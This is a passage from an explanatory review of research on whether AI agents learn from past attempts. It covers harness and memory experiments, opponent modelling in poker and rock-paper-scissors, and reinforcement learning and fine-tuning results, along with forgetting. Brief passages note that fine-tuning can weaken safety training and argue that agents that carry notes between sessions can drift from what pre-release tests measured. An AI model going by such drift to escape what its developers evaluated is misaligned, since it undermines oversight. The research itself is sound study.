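Opus 5 gained 21.3 points in OpenCode and 27.1 in Claude Code. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 14.5 in OpenCode and 22.2 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Li and colleagues attribute the larger gains in Claude Code and Codex to companies training their models on their own harnesses and designing those harnesses around their models.

OpenCode did better than the special learning methods with the two stronger models, Opus 5 and Kimi K3. OpenCode lets the model decide when to reread earlier feedback, do a calculation or check a plan. The learning methods follow fixed steps, so an agent using them can't stop mid-episode to investigate a surprising result. OpenCode was also cheaper in several of these comparisons, because it carries out several actions from a single response and removes repeated text.

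### Raw histories against summaries

The average learning gain across Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5 Mini was 11.4 points with full histories, 10.0 with Reflexion's written reflections, 6.7 with ReasoningBank's lessons, 6.2 with EvoTest and 0.8 with AWM's workflows. AWM learns only from successes, and an agent new to a game has few.

The advantage of full histories comes mostly from Kimi K3. With Opus 5, full histories, reflections and ReasoningBank all gave gains between 11.4 and 12.3 points, and EvoTest had the highest average score. A strong model may write better summaries that lose less useful information.

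A summary of earlier attempts can mislead an agent, as happened in Gemforge, a game about combining ingredients into valuable gems. An Opus 5 agent using EvoTest tried to fuse jade with opal and got worthless slag. Its instructions for later episodes then prohibited fusing any gems of that level or the next, including combinations it had never tried. It scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 out of a possible 791. With the full record, the agent could have seen that the rule was based on a single failure.

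But keeping the record doesn't guarantee the agent will reconsider. Another Opus 5 agent, this time in OpenCode, wrote "never combine tier-3 gems" after one failed fusion. It treated its list of recipes as complete and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points.

### New versions of the same game

For the ten games whose details change between episodes, Li and colleagues also ran a control in which the agent played the same version in all ten episodes. The table shows the learning slope in points per episode.

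| Agent | Same version every time | New version every time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |

Sonnet 5 improved fastest when nothing changed between attempts, but its rate of improvement fell by more than half when the details changed. Much of its improvement on the repeated version must therefore have come from remembering particular answers. Opus 5 kept about 86% of its rate of improvement, so most of what it learned was a rule it could still apply when the details changed.

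In SynergyCorp, for example, the player has to win promotion from a series of bosses. Opus 5 had learned in earlier episodes which objects on a boss's desk went with which preferences, and it used those objects as clues to what new bosses preferred. Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash tested each new boss from scratch.

This is better evidence of transfer than most of the memory experiments, because the agents could not have known these rules from training. However, the transfer is still between versions of one game. Li and colleagues did not test whether learning one game, such as pleasing a boss, helps an agent play another, such as breeding butterflies.

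### The human comparison

Between 21 and 30 college students played each game through the same text interface, without code or AI tools. Li and colleagues report that the top human players reached higher peak scores than any agent. However, they chose those players separately for each game, based on their peak scores.

| Player | Peak score | Average score | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
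| Best five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |
| All students | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |

The first row may combine scores from as many as 20 people, each the best of two or three dozen at one game, while the agents' figures are averages over three runs. Even so, the agents come within a few points of the first row on peak score and are well ahead of it on average score. The typical student did much worse than the leading agents and learned less than half as much.

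Li and colleagues also compared how people and agents explored. In the games that never change, the top three students repeated themselves less than the agents did. The similarity between action sequences in consecutive episodes was 0.54 for the students and 0.66 for the agents, where 1 means identical. After a drop in score, the students set a new personal best in the next episode in 13 of 39 cases (33%), and the agents did so in 52 of 238 (22%).

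The difference in repetition fits the Gemforge runs and the narrow choice of decks in Earthborne Rangers. The difference in recovery is less convincing, partly because selecting students for their high peaks also favors records that contain a new best. The agents all ran Opus 5 in the simpler harness, and those without memory couldn't have learned from a setback.

People did best in games that required a new idea, such as Gemforge, while agents did best in those that required a long sequence of exact steps or a lot of calculation. Persistence may explain some of this difference. In Model Auditor, one of the two best students ran 40 tests of the machine in the first episode, then 17, 17, 1 and 0 in the next four.

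### Why the two benchmarks disagreed

Nobody has varied the differences between these benchmarks one at a time, but the harness is unlikely to explain why their results differ. Ou and Burnham tried Claude Code and Codex on Earthborne Rangers in a few informal experiments and saw no significant improvement, although both harnesses helped a good deal in the invented games.

The generation of the model explains more, because the flat scores came from models older than most of those that Li and colleagues tested, and later models did learn the board game. Opus 5.5's best gain in the board game was five of 21 objectives, or 24% of the maximum. It gained a similar 23 points in the invented games, though this match is partly luck because the two measures differ. Generation can't be the whole explanation either, because GPT-5 Mini, an older and much weaker model than Opus 4.8, gained 9 points in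 the invented games.

Length probably matters because it affects how much of its earlier play an agent can remember. Earthborne Rangers fills an agent's context window several times in a single play. Each time, the harness replaces the older material with a summary, a step called compaction, so by the tenth play the agent has little left of the first except its notes. In the invented games, agents could usually still consult the original record. Epoch AI found that triggering compaction earlier raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and lowered Fable 5's by 11.9. Each change amounts to two to three objectives, as much as most of the newer models gained from practice.

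The invented games also give clearer feedback. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a careful agent can work out what caused it. In Earthborne Rangers, a player who finishes with eight objectives can't easily tell whether to blame the deck, the route or one bad fight. But the game gives immediate feedback on fatigue, and the older models didn't get better at handling that either.

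Earthborne Rangers comes with a full rulebook, so it has fewer hidden rules to discover than most of the invented games, yet the agents found it harder to learn. Discovering a hidden rule can raise an agent's score immediately and permanently, but knowing that fatigue is bad helps only if the agent makes dozens of sensible decisions about it in every play. The large gains in the invented games are therefore mainly evidence that agents can learn rules, while Earthborne Rangers is closer to a test of strategic skill.

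Too little exploration held agents back in both benchmarks, especially in Earthborne Rangers, where the choice of deck can double the score. Trying more decks is not enough, though, because an agent also has to work out why one deck did better than another. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8, but Ou and Burnham found no sign that any of these models learned from it.

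### ARC-AGI-3

The puzzle worlds in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions. Each world has several levels, so what an agent learns on an early level can help on a later one.

GPT-6 Astra's results depended heavily on how it carried that knowledge forward. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and its best score was 62.7%. The other also preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders can't read, and Astra's best score rose to 99.9%. At the "medium" reasoning setting, Astra scored 38.6% with notes alone and 98.4% with its reasoning preserved. Astra could evidently solve the puzzles, and most of its failures in the standard harness came from information missing from its notes.

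It also learned quickly, using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. According to ARC Prize, the model wrote down each world's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the situation and planning moves. This looks more like building a model of the world than repeating what worked on the last level.

A harness can make a similar difference to a weaker model. NVIDIA (2026) connected Claude Opus 5 to AVO, a system it had built for long programming jobs. AVO has a persistent memory and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. With it, Opus 5 completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games, and the score rose from a baseline of 30% to 100%. But because the games were public, the engineers could have adjusted the system to them.

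Improvements made on known games may not carry over to new ones. EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games* (2026) reports a study in which language models revised an agent's harness while working on one group of ARC-AGI-3 games. The revised harnesses did better on those games, but on games held back for testing, the average gain was 2.8 points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 7.4), so there may have been no real improvement.

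### Do agents learn to read their opponents?

Unlike the hidden rules of an invented game, an opponent's play can change. A player who improves against one opponent may have learned how that opponent chooses its moves, or found a routine that happens to beat it.

Belle, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Agents of Change*, had agents play two-player Settlers of Catan, a board game won by the first player to reach ten points, against a fixed program that looks two moves ahead. After every five games, one agent studied the results and rewrote the playing agent's instructions. After ten rounds of this on a small map, the playing agent used the best set of instructions for ten games on the full map.

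Claude 3.7's average rose from 3.7 points with minimal instructions to 7.2 with the rewritten ones. With instructions based on human advice, it averaged only 4.1. GPT-4o improved from 3.6 to 4.4 and Mistral Large from 3.6 to 3.7. The final ten games were new, so the exaggeration that usually comes from choosing the best of ten versions doesn't explain Claude's score. In a variant where the agents wrote a game-playing program from scratch, the best version averaged 2.8 points, compared with 2.3 for random play. The best version's score came from the same games used to choose it, so even that small lead may be luck.

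The Catan experiment doesn't show that the agents understood their opponent. The opposing program never changed its method, so any instructions that worked against it would keep working. The rewriting agent could also search the web, where there is plenty of advice on Catan. Claude's games also became longer, at about 136 turns instead of 81, which gives even a losing player more time to collect points.

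*From Player to Master* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested opponent modelling much more directly, using limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, and six-round games of rock-paper-scissors. Each opponent was a language model following a written strategy, such as playing quietly until the last card and then bluffing. In poker, the players swapped seats and replayed the same cards to reduce the effect of luck.

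In their system, MemoPilot, an ordinary model plays the games, and its weights never change. After each game, a separate model writes up to 512 tokens of notes (a token is a word or part of one). The notes contain an analysis of the last game, a list of beliefs about the opponent with the evidence for each, and instructions for the next game. The player sees only the instructions. Cai and colleagues trained the note-writer in advance by rewarding notes that led to a better result in the next game than other notes written at the same point. They then tested it against opponents it had not met in training.

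The table gives average results over five games. The rock-paper-scissors figure is rounds won minus rounds lost, with a maximum of 6. The poker figure is in chips.

| What the player received | Rock-paper-scissors | Poker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 | −1.36 |
| Full record of earlier games | 0.02 | −1.22 |
| ReasoningBank's lessons | 0.81 | −1.14 |
| Notes from the same writer before training | 0.21 | −0.23 |
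| The opponent's actual strategy | 0.75 | −0.48 |
| A counter-strategy written by experienced players | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| MemoPilot's notes | 3.28 | 2.03 |

A player that was told its opponent's actual strategy struggled to turn that knowledge into good decisions, so it won only slightly more rounds of rock-paper-scissors than it lost and still lost chips at poker. MemoPilot's notes helped much more because they told the player what to do and because the writer revised them after each game. They worked almost as well for a larger player that was not used in the training.

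Full histories were nearly useless here, unlike in the invented games. The players were older Qwen models, weaker than most of the models Li and colleagues tested. It is also hard to judge an opponent from a few games of poker, because the cards affect every result.

The clearest evidence that the agent's notes described a particular opponent is that they lowered its score when the opponent changed. After five games of rock-paper-scissors against one opponent, the agent scored 5.22 in the next five against the same opponent but only 2.56 against a new one. Without any earlier games, it would have scored 3.28 against the new opponent.

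In poker, five games against someone else raised the agent's score against a new opponent from 2.03 to 3.26, not far below the 3.58 it reached against an opponent it already knew. Most of what it had learned about poker was therefore useful against several opponents. (An agent that starts fresh also has to play its first game without notes, which accounts for some of the difference.)

In one published example, the notes included the beliefs that the opponent raised too often and that the player should stop folding and raise back. The player lost 3 chips in the game before these notes and won 32 in the game after. One of the beliefs was labelled "Confirmed" after only two games, which is very little evidence in poker.

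So an agent with a trained note-writer can form a simple model of its opponent, revise it and use it to win. Agents without that training mostly failed to do this. ReasoningBank's lessons barely helped in poker. In tests by Asawa and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 learned almost nothing about its poker opponents, even with its full history.

The opponents in these experiments were also easy to model because each followed one written strategy throughout. MemoPilot's poker score fell from 2.03 to 1.21 when Cai and colleagues changed the opponent every two games, and to 1.25 against an opponent that kept its own notes. Both scores are still far better than the −1.36 of a player without memory. But because MemoPilot is cautious about revising its beliefs, an opponent could exploit it by deliberately changing strategy once MemoPilot has settled on a counter-strategy.

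## Does training on past attempts build skill that notes do not?

Training can give an agent skill that carries over to unfamiliar tasks, which notes mostly have not done. But in the clearest example, a small model learned by imitating a stronger one. Agents that train on their own attempts improve a lot at the tasks they practise but usually only a little at others, and they learn very slowly from tasks they almost never solve.

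### Fine-tuning on successful attempts

The simplest way to turn attempts into changes in the weights is to have the agent try many tasks, keep the trajectories that succeeded, and fine-tune the model to predict the actions in them. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −[log p(a(1) | s(1)) + ... + log p(a(N) | s(N))]

where s(i) is what the agent had seen before step i, a(i) is the action it took, and p is the probability the model gives that action. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to take the same actions in the same situations. Every action in a successful trajectory counts equally, including the pointless ones, so the model can pick up bad habits, much as agents with saved trajectories copied old mistakes.

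In practice, the trajectories often come from people or stronger models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, point out that an agent trained this way never sees the results of its own mistakes. When it makes one in use, it ends up in a situation its training did not cover, and more errors follow. They therefore have the model also try other actions at each step of the expert trajectories. In one version, the model learns to predict what happens next, such as the error message after it enters an invalid date on a flight-booking site. In the other, it trains on its own explanations of why the expert's actions were better. Neither version needs a score, and both beat plain imitation in all eight environments tested.

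### Reinforcement learning on a group of attempts

Reinforcement learning also uses the failures. The agent attempts the same task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. A widely used algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each attempt with the others in its group. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) gives the formula for an attempt's advantage, which sets the direction and strength of the change:

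A(i) = (r(i) − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε)

Here r(i) is the reward for attempt i, std(r) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

A rare success changes the model more than a routine one. Suppose an agent tries four times to buy the right lamp and succeeds only the first time. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each failure has one of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. If three of the four attempts had succeeded, each success would have had an advantage of only about 0.58, and the one failure about −1.73.

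If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the agent learns nothing. This makes hard tasks slow to learn. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time will have no success in about 92% of groups of eight, and it will learn nothing from those groups. The formula also gives every action in an attempt the same advantage, so the agent needs many attempts to distinguish useful actions from irrelevant ones.

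Training can greatly improve an agent's performance on tasks like the ones it practises. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used GRPO to train two small Qwen models in five environments. The smaller model went from 13.2% to 91.8% on ALFWorld's household tasks. On WebShop, training the larger model only on easy requests raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5 out of 100.

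In environments the agents had not trained in, the average gain was only 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger. A few skills carried over. A model trained on answering questions with a search engine rose from 28.6 to 47.1 on WebShop, because it had learned to search for the key details instead of pasting the customer's whole request. But a model trained in BabyAI, a simple grid world that lists the valid actions at every step, fell from 28.6 to 10.3 on WebShop. Xi and colleagues think it had come to depend on the list.

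### Reflect, retry and absorb

If an agent learns nothing when every attempt fails, researchers can help it succeed during training and then remove the help. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*. The agent attempts a task and receives feedback. If it did badly, it writes a reflection and tries again, as in Reflexion. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model using both attempts and the reflection, which gets the same reward as the retry it led to. Finally, the model trains on its successful retries with the reflection removed from the prompt, so it learns to act the same way without it.

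The table shows the final rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1. In FrozenLake, the agent must cross a grid without falling into holes, and in Sokoban it must push boxes onto targets. The agents had to work out the rules of both games themselves. In the last column, the agent saw its first attempt before retrying but did not write a reflection.

| Task and model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Reflect, retry and absorb | Without the reflection |
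|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Sokoban, Olmo-3-7B | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| FrozenLake, Qwen3-4B | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| FrozenLake, Olmo-3-7B | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| HotPotQA, Qwen3-4B | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| HotPotQA, Olmo-3-7B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The method beat ordinary reinforcement learning in all six cases, using about the same amount of computing per task. The huge gain on Sokoban is unusual because ordinary training made little progress there, presumably because nearly every group of attempts failed. About two thirds of Qwen's gain remained without the reflection, so much of it came from retrying with feedback and learning from the successful attempts.

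Shi and colleagues also let the agent reuse good reflections from earlier tasks during training. This made little difference except on FrozenLake, where it raised Qwen's reward from 0.86 to 0.94. On Sokoban, Olmo scored slightly higher without the stored reflections (0.24 against 0.20), perhaps because early mistakes stayed in the store and misled it.

### Training only on explanations

Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, only on its own explanations of what it had done, not directly on its actions. The model worked as an agent that tried to fix faults in real software. After each attempt, it wrote about a decision that had mattered, the evidence for or against that decision, any correction, and when the lesson would apply again. They then trained it to predict the text of these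 explanations. The model could not see the explanations in later attempts, so any benefit had to come from changes to its weights.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software faults not used in training, the new method raised the agent's score from 44.2% to 49.2%. GRPO raised it to 48.0%, a difference of only six tasks. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the agent started at 23.9% and reached 25.3% with GRPO. The paper reports two figures for the new method, 26.8% in its summary and 29.0% in its main text. The new method's clearer advantage is speed. It passed GRPO's score on SWE-bench Verified after 1.3 hours of training, while GRPO took 8.3 hours.

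It also worked just as well when the agent did not know whether its fix had passed the final tests. A coding agent can run its own tests as it works, so its trajectory already contains a good deal of feedback. That may be why the result differs from the experiments on retries, in which reflection without outside feedback often made answers worse.

Because the method needs no successes, it might teach an agent to solve tasks that GRPO cannot learn from. Light and colleagues trained separate copies of the model on individual tasks that it had failed in all 64 attempts. After 40 rounds of training, the success rate reached 1.75% on one task and 3.29% on another. These results are weak evidence of a new ability. A model with a constant 1.75% success rate would fail 64 times in a row about a third of the time, so the original model may already have been able to solve the first task occasionally.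 The result on a third task is more convincing, because the model began with two successes in 64 attempts and reached a success rate of about 12%.

### Training an agent to explore first

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an agent only for what happens in the current episode, so the agent has no reason to spend an early attempt gathering information. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, changed this with a method called LaMer. The agent gets up to three episodes at the same task and writes a reflection after each failure. Training gives each action credit for later episodes too:

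credit = g(n) + γ × g(n+1) + γ² × g(n+2) + ...

Here g(n) is the reward still to come in the current episode, the later terms are the total rewards of the following episodes, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later episodes count. Jiang and colleagues normally set γ to 0.6. If the agent fails the first episode but learns something that lets it win the second, its actions in the first episode still receive 0.6 of the reward, or 0.36 if it doesn't win until the third.

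The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents using the small model Qwen3-4B solved on the first try and within three tries. The ordinary agent had no memory of its earlier tries.

| Method | Sokoban, first / within three | Minesweeper, first / within three | WebShop, first / within three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion, no training | 6.4 / 12.1 | 5.5 / 9.8 | 2.7 / 3.5 |
| Best ordinary reinforcement learning | 41.6 / 44.1 | 52.0 / 55.1 | 73.4 / 75.2 |
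| LaMer | 42.4 / 55.9 | 44.1 / 74.4 | 67.8 / 89.1 |

LaMer's agent did worse than the ordinary agent on its first try at Minesweeper and WebShop but much better by its third, as one would expect from an agent that explores first. Writing reflections barely helped the untrained model, so notes alone would not have produced these results.

However, some of LaMer's gain may come from variety. The ordinary agent tended to repeat itself, so its second and third tries added little, while LaMer's agent kept trying different things. Varied attempts would have solved more tasks even if they were independent of each other. But the content of the memory also mattered. LaMer reached 34.8% on Sokoban when the agent could see only its past trajectories, and 56.4% when it could see only its reflections. Untrained agents usually got more from full records than from written advice, so training may teach an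 agent to write advice it can use.

The training also helped on tasks the agent had not practised. After training on four kinds of ALFWorld task, LaMer's agent solved 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for the ordinary agent. On tasks that involved moving two objects, it solved 50.2%, compared with 36.0%. These are all household tasks in the same environment, so the results do not show that learning to explore in one kind of game helps in another. LaMer took about twice as long to train, because an agent can't begin its second episode until it has finished the first.

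### New ability, or old solutions more often?

An agent that solves more tasks after training may have gained a new ability, or it may just be more likely to use a method it already used occasionally. Researchers try to tell which by giving the model many attempts at each task before and after training. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the untrained model should solve as many tasks as the trained one when both have enough attempts.

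*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues in which trained and untrained models solved about the same mathematics problems after many attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds that training can make some rare solutions disappear. Under the group formula, an agent gets no reward for a solution it never produces, which explains why training has difficulty adding new ones.

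Zhai and colleagues argue that agents are different because they can combine several steps, each using the result of the last. They tested this on questions such as the nationality of a film's director, which takes one search for the director and another for the nationality. They gave each version of a model 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions. The untrained version solved 77 at least once, and the version trained with reinforcement learning solved 81. A version trained to imitate expert trajectories on the same training questions solved 73.

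The evidence that reinforcement learning created a new ability is weak. After training, the model solved five questions that the untrained model had missed and missed one that it had solved. If training made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 22% of the time. On a single attempt, the trained model did slightly worse than the untrained one, at 33.5% against 36.3%. There is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning worked better than imitation, because it solved nine questions that imitation missed, while imitation solved only one that reinforcement learning missed. Imitation also made the agent's searches much less varied. In 64 attempts at a question, the agent used about 15 different sequences of searches after imitation, compared with 40 before training and 46 after reinforcement learning.

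Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the places where training changes what a model writes. Reinforcement learning had raised a small model's score on 120 competition mathematics problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the untrained model write the solutions, but replaced its next token with the trained model's choice wherever the two models' first choices differed. Replacing about 4% of the tokens this way recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% of the gain by itself.

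In the same experiment, making the untrained model favour its own most likely solutions brought no consistent gain, so training had done more than make the model's usual answers more frequent. But the untrained model could do nearly all of the work itself once it had help with a few decisions. With this help, it also solved more problems than the trained model over 256 attempts (67.5% against 61.4%), which again suggests that training had narrowed the range of solutions.

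The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by making simpler ones more reliable until the model can combine them. An agent that gets each step of a ten-step task right 60% of the time will complete the whole task only about 0.6% of the time. If training raises each step to 90%, it will succeed about 35% of the time. The untrained agent could already do every step, but a developer who gave it ten attempts at the whole task would probably have concluded that it couldn't do it.

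### Notes and training on the same tasks

Few experiments compare notes and training directly. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) built *Continual-ARC* to do this. An agent works through 200 coloured-grid puzzles from the ARC series, based on 25 hidden rules. Each rule comes up eight times, in short bursts separated by long gaps. The grid is new each time, so the agent can reuse a stored rule but not a stored answer.

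At the start of each puzzle, the agent sees only a label for the rule and the grid it has to transform. It can submit an answer and learn whether it is right, or ask for an example of the rule being applied. Each wrong answer or example uses one point, and the agent is allowed at most eight of each. A failed puzzle counts as all 16 points, however the agent failed. An agent that solves a puzzle after two examples and two wrong answers has therefore used 4 of its 16 points, or 25%.

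The benchmark compares an agent's spending with that of a memory-wiped control and of an imaginary agent with perfect memory. The perfect agent pays as much as the control the first time it meets a rule and nothing after that. The share learned is

L = (U₀ − U) / (U₀ − U*)

where U is the average share of the budget that the agent used, U₀ is the control's share and U* is the perfect agent's. If the control used 80%, the perfect agent 10% and the real agent 45%, then L would be 35 / 70, or 0.5. An agent that does worse than the control has a negative score.

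After the 200 puzzles, Lenton and colleagues freeze the agent's notes and weights and test it separately on 100 new puzzles that use the 25 familiar rules and 100 puzzles with rules it has never seen. In each test, they measure the fraction of the control's spending that the agent saves, (U₀ − U) / U₀. The main experiments used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and a stronger one, GLM-5.3 Flash. The table shows the savings as percentages.

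| Model | What it kept | Familiar rules | Unseen rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Its own notes | −1 | −1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | The examples it had paid for | 37 | −1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | A program for each rule | 65 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Changes to its weights | 57 | 29 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Its own notes | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Its own notes, with expert instructions | 74 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | A program for each rule | 81 | 5 |

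Notes saved little or nothing on unseen rules. The largest saving, GLM's 7%, was within the margin of error. The model with changed weights saved 29%, and it solved 49% of the unseen puzzles, compared with 19% for its control. On the original 200 puzzles, its share learned was 0.43.

Notes did poorly even on familiar rules unless the agent had detailed instructions. GLM wrote down a rule for every kind of puzzle, but its harness showed it only six notes per session, selected before the puzzle was known. GLM saw the right note on only 40 of 154 occasions. When the instructions told GLM to write a program for each rule, test it, save it and reuse it, its savings rose to 74%. GPT-6 Luna, a commercial model, showed the same pattern in three harnesses, saving nothing measurable with their usual instructions and 62% to 72% with the detailed ones.

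None of this helped with unseen rules. All the puzzles in the 200-puzzle sequence use rules built from the same 160 basic operations, and the unseen rules are built from similar ones. An agent could have saved these operations and combined them in new ways, but the agents saved solutions to particular puzzles.

### A student with a stronger teacher

Qwen, the model that did well on unseen rules, learned by imitating another model, GLM, rather than from its own successes. Qwen played the puzzles, and at each point GLM wrote what it would have done instead. Qwen then trained to reproduce GLM's replies, including the reasoning. This method, called DAgger, avoids the usual weakness of imitation because the student is shown what to do in the situations its own mistakes lead to. GLM also had expert advice on how to play, which Qwen never saw.

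GLM could already solve about 94% of the unseen puzzles, so the training mostly passed its existing skill on to the student. The student trained on 21,047 replies totalling 21.3 million tokens, or 162 times its context window. In other runs, GLM wrote notes for Qwen, which saved almost nothing on unseen rules. GLM's skill evidently passed much better through the weights than through notes, but the notes contained far less information than the training data.

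Some of the 29% also came from learning to use the harness. Untrained Qwen solved only 18 of the 100 unseen puzzles in the harness but 31 in a simple loop without coding tools. Giving untrained Qwen the teacher's playing advice as text saved 9% of the control's spending, and training saved another 19 percentage points. Compared with Qwen in the simple loop, the trained model would save about 18%. The trained model still solved more puzzles than any untrained version of Qwen, so it must have learned something about the puzzles themselves.

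Lenton and colleagues also tried two other kinds of training, and both failed. Reinforcement learning used only the games the student won, and progress stalled after a few early wins. In self-distillation, the student saw the teacher's move and then trained to choose that move without seeing it. The student often mistook the teacher's move for one it had already made, and ended up playing worse than before training. These were first attempts on a small model, so better versions may work. But *Continual-ARC* does not yet show an agent building general skill from its own attempts.

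More varied practice did help. When the student trained on puzzles from two users, covering 50 rules in total, its saving on unseen rules rose to 40%. With four users and 100 rules, the saving was 39%, but retraining the model from the start on all four users' data raised it to 46%.

### Training an agent to use its notes

Training and notes can also work together. In *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), the company Engram gave models a fixed set of notes on a large body of documents and used reinforcement learning to teach them when to read the notes and when to check the original files. Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points compared with using the same notes without training. The benefit lasted after 23 million tokens of edits to the notes, so the models had apparently learned how to use notes in general rather than memorizing these particular ones.

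Engram works on AI memory and has an interest in the result. Another model also wrote the notes. But many agents in earlier experiments had the right information and failed to use it, so training agents to use what they know may help more than better notes would. LaMer's agent also learned to use its reflections through training.

### Forgetting

Training on new tasks can damage old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. An agent that trains on web shopping may get worse at coding. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can also weaken a model's reasoning or its safety training. The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes examples of the old tasks into the new training data. Lenton and colleagues found no measurable forgetting in *Continual-ARC*, where the student retrained on every game so far.

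Reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting than imitation through supervised fine-tuning. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained robot-control models on one task after another and found that they forgot little with reinforcement learning but a great deal with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning pushes a model towards the actions in the data, however unlikely the model was to take them. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only actions the model already takes, so it tends to change the model less. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) trained a small Qwen model to answer science questions and found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's existing internal structure but learned the new task more slowly than fine-tuning.

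Agents trained with reinforcement learning can keep old skills well while learning new ones. Xi and colleagues trained a model on WebShop and then on TextCraft, a game about making items. Its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3, and it did slightly better on TextCraft than a model trained on that game alone. When training covered five environments in sequence, forgetting was more noticeable on ALFWorld and on questions that required a search engine, the two environments to which other skills transferred least.

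Reinforcement learning does not always prevent forgetting. Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* that attempts with the same reward can differ greatly in how far they depart from the model's earlier behaviour, and that the model forgets more when they depart further. Their method takes this into account and substantially reduced forgetting on sequences of image tasks. *TSRL* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on selected examples and also reports less forgetting than earlier methods for training agents.

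### Why agents rarely train while in use

If forgetting is manageable, an agent could in principle train a little after every task. The main obstacle is finding something reliable to learn from. A puzzle can be marked right or wrong, but as Zhang, Chen and colleagues note in their work on early experience, a website may accept a form without showing whether the agent filled in each field correctly. Many real tasks also can't be reset, so an agent can't make eight attempts at the same purchase and compare them. Learning from a stronger model solves part of this problem, but the best models have no stronger model to imitate.

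Cost is another obstacle. Training the student on one user's 200 puzzles took 263 GPU hours and cost $1,182. The teacher's replies cost another $71, bringing the total to about $6 per puzzle. Most of this was wasted, since 152 of the 177 training rounds left the model unchanged. A better schedule would surely be cheaper, but writing a note costs almost nothing by comparison.

Users also can't directly retrain a model whose weights its developer keeps private. The developer could do it for them, but if one model learns from many people, what it learns from one user could reach another. Each update might make the model worse at something else, so the developer would have to test it again before anyone used it. It is usually easier to keep the weights fixed during use and train a later model on records of many sessions.

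## Does starting each session from a blank state prevent learning?

A blank start prevents learning across sessions only if nothing from an earlier session reaches a later one. Nothing carries over between bare calls to a model, but many of the agents that companies sell in 2026 keep notes, share them with other copies of the agent, or leave files for the next session. A single session can also be long enough for an agent to try a task many times.

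### The argument from statelessness

At its strongest, the argument runs as follows. A model's output depends only on its weights and on the text in its context window. The developer fixes the weights before release. When a session ends, the contents of the context window disappear. An agent might discover an excellent method on Monday, but on Tuesday the same weights receive the same instructions, and every possible response is exactly as likely as it was before. In symbols, the model draws its output y from

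p(y | w, x)

where w is the weights and x is the input. Unless w or x changes, Tuesday's session can differ from Monday's only by chance.

This would be reassuring if it described real use, because a developer's tests before release would then be as good a guide to the thousandth session as to the first.

The reasoning is correct for a bare model call, in which a program sends text to the model, receives text back and stores nothing. It also holds for an agent with tools if the harness saves no notes and someone restores everything the agent changed. In the invented games, agents without memory gained nothing from one episode to the next.

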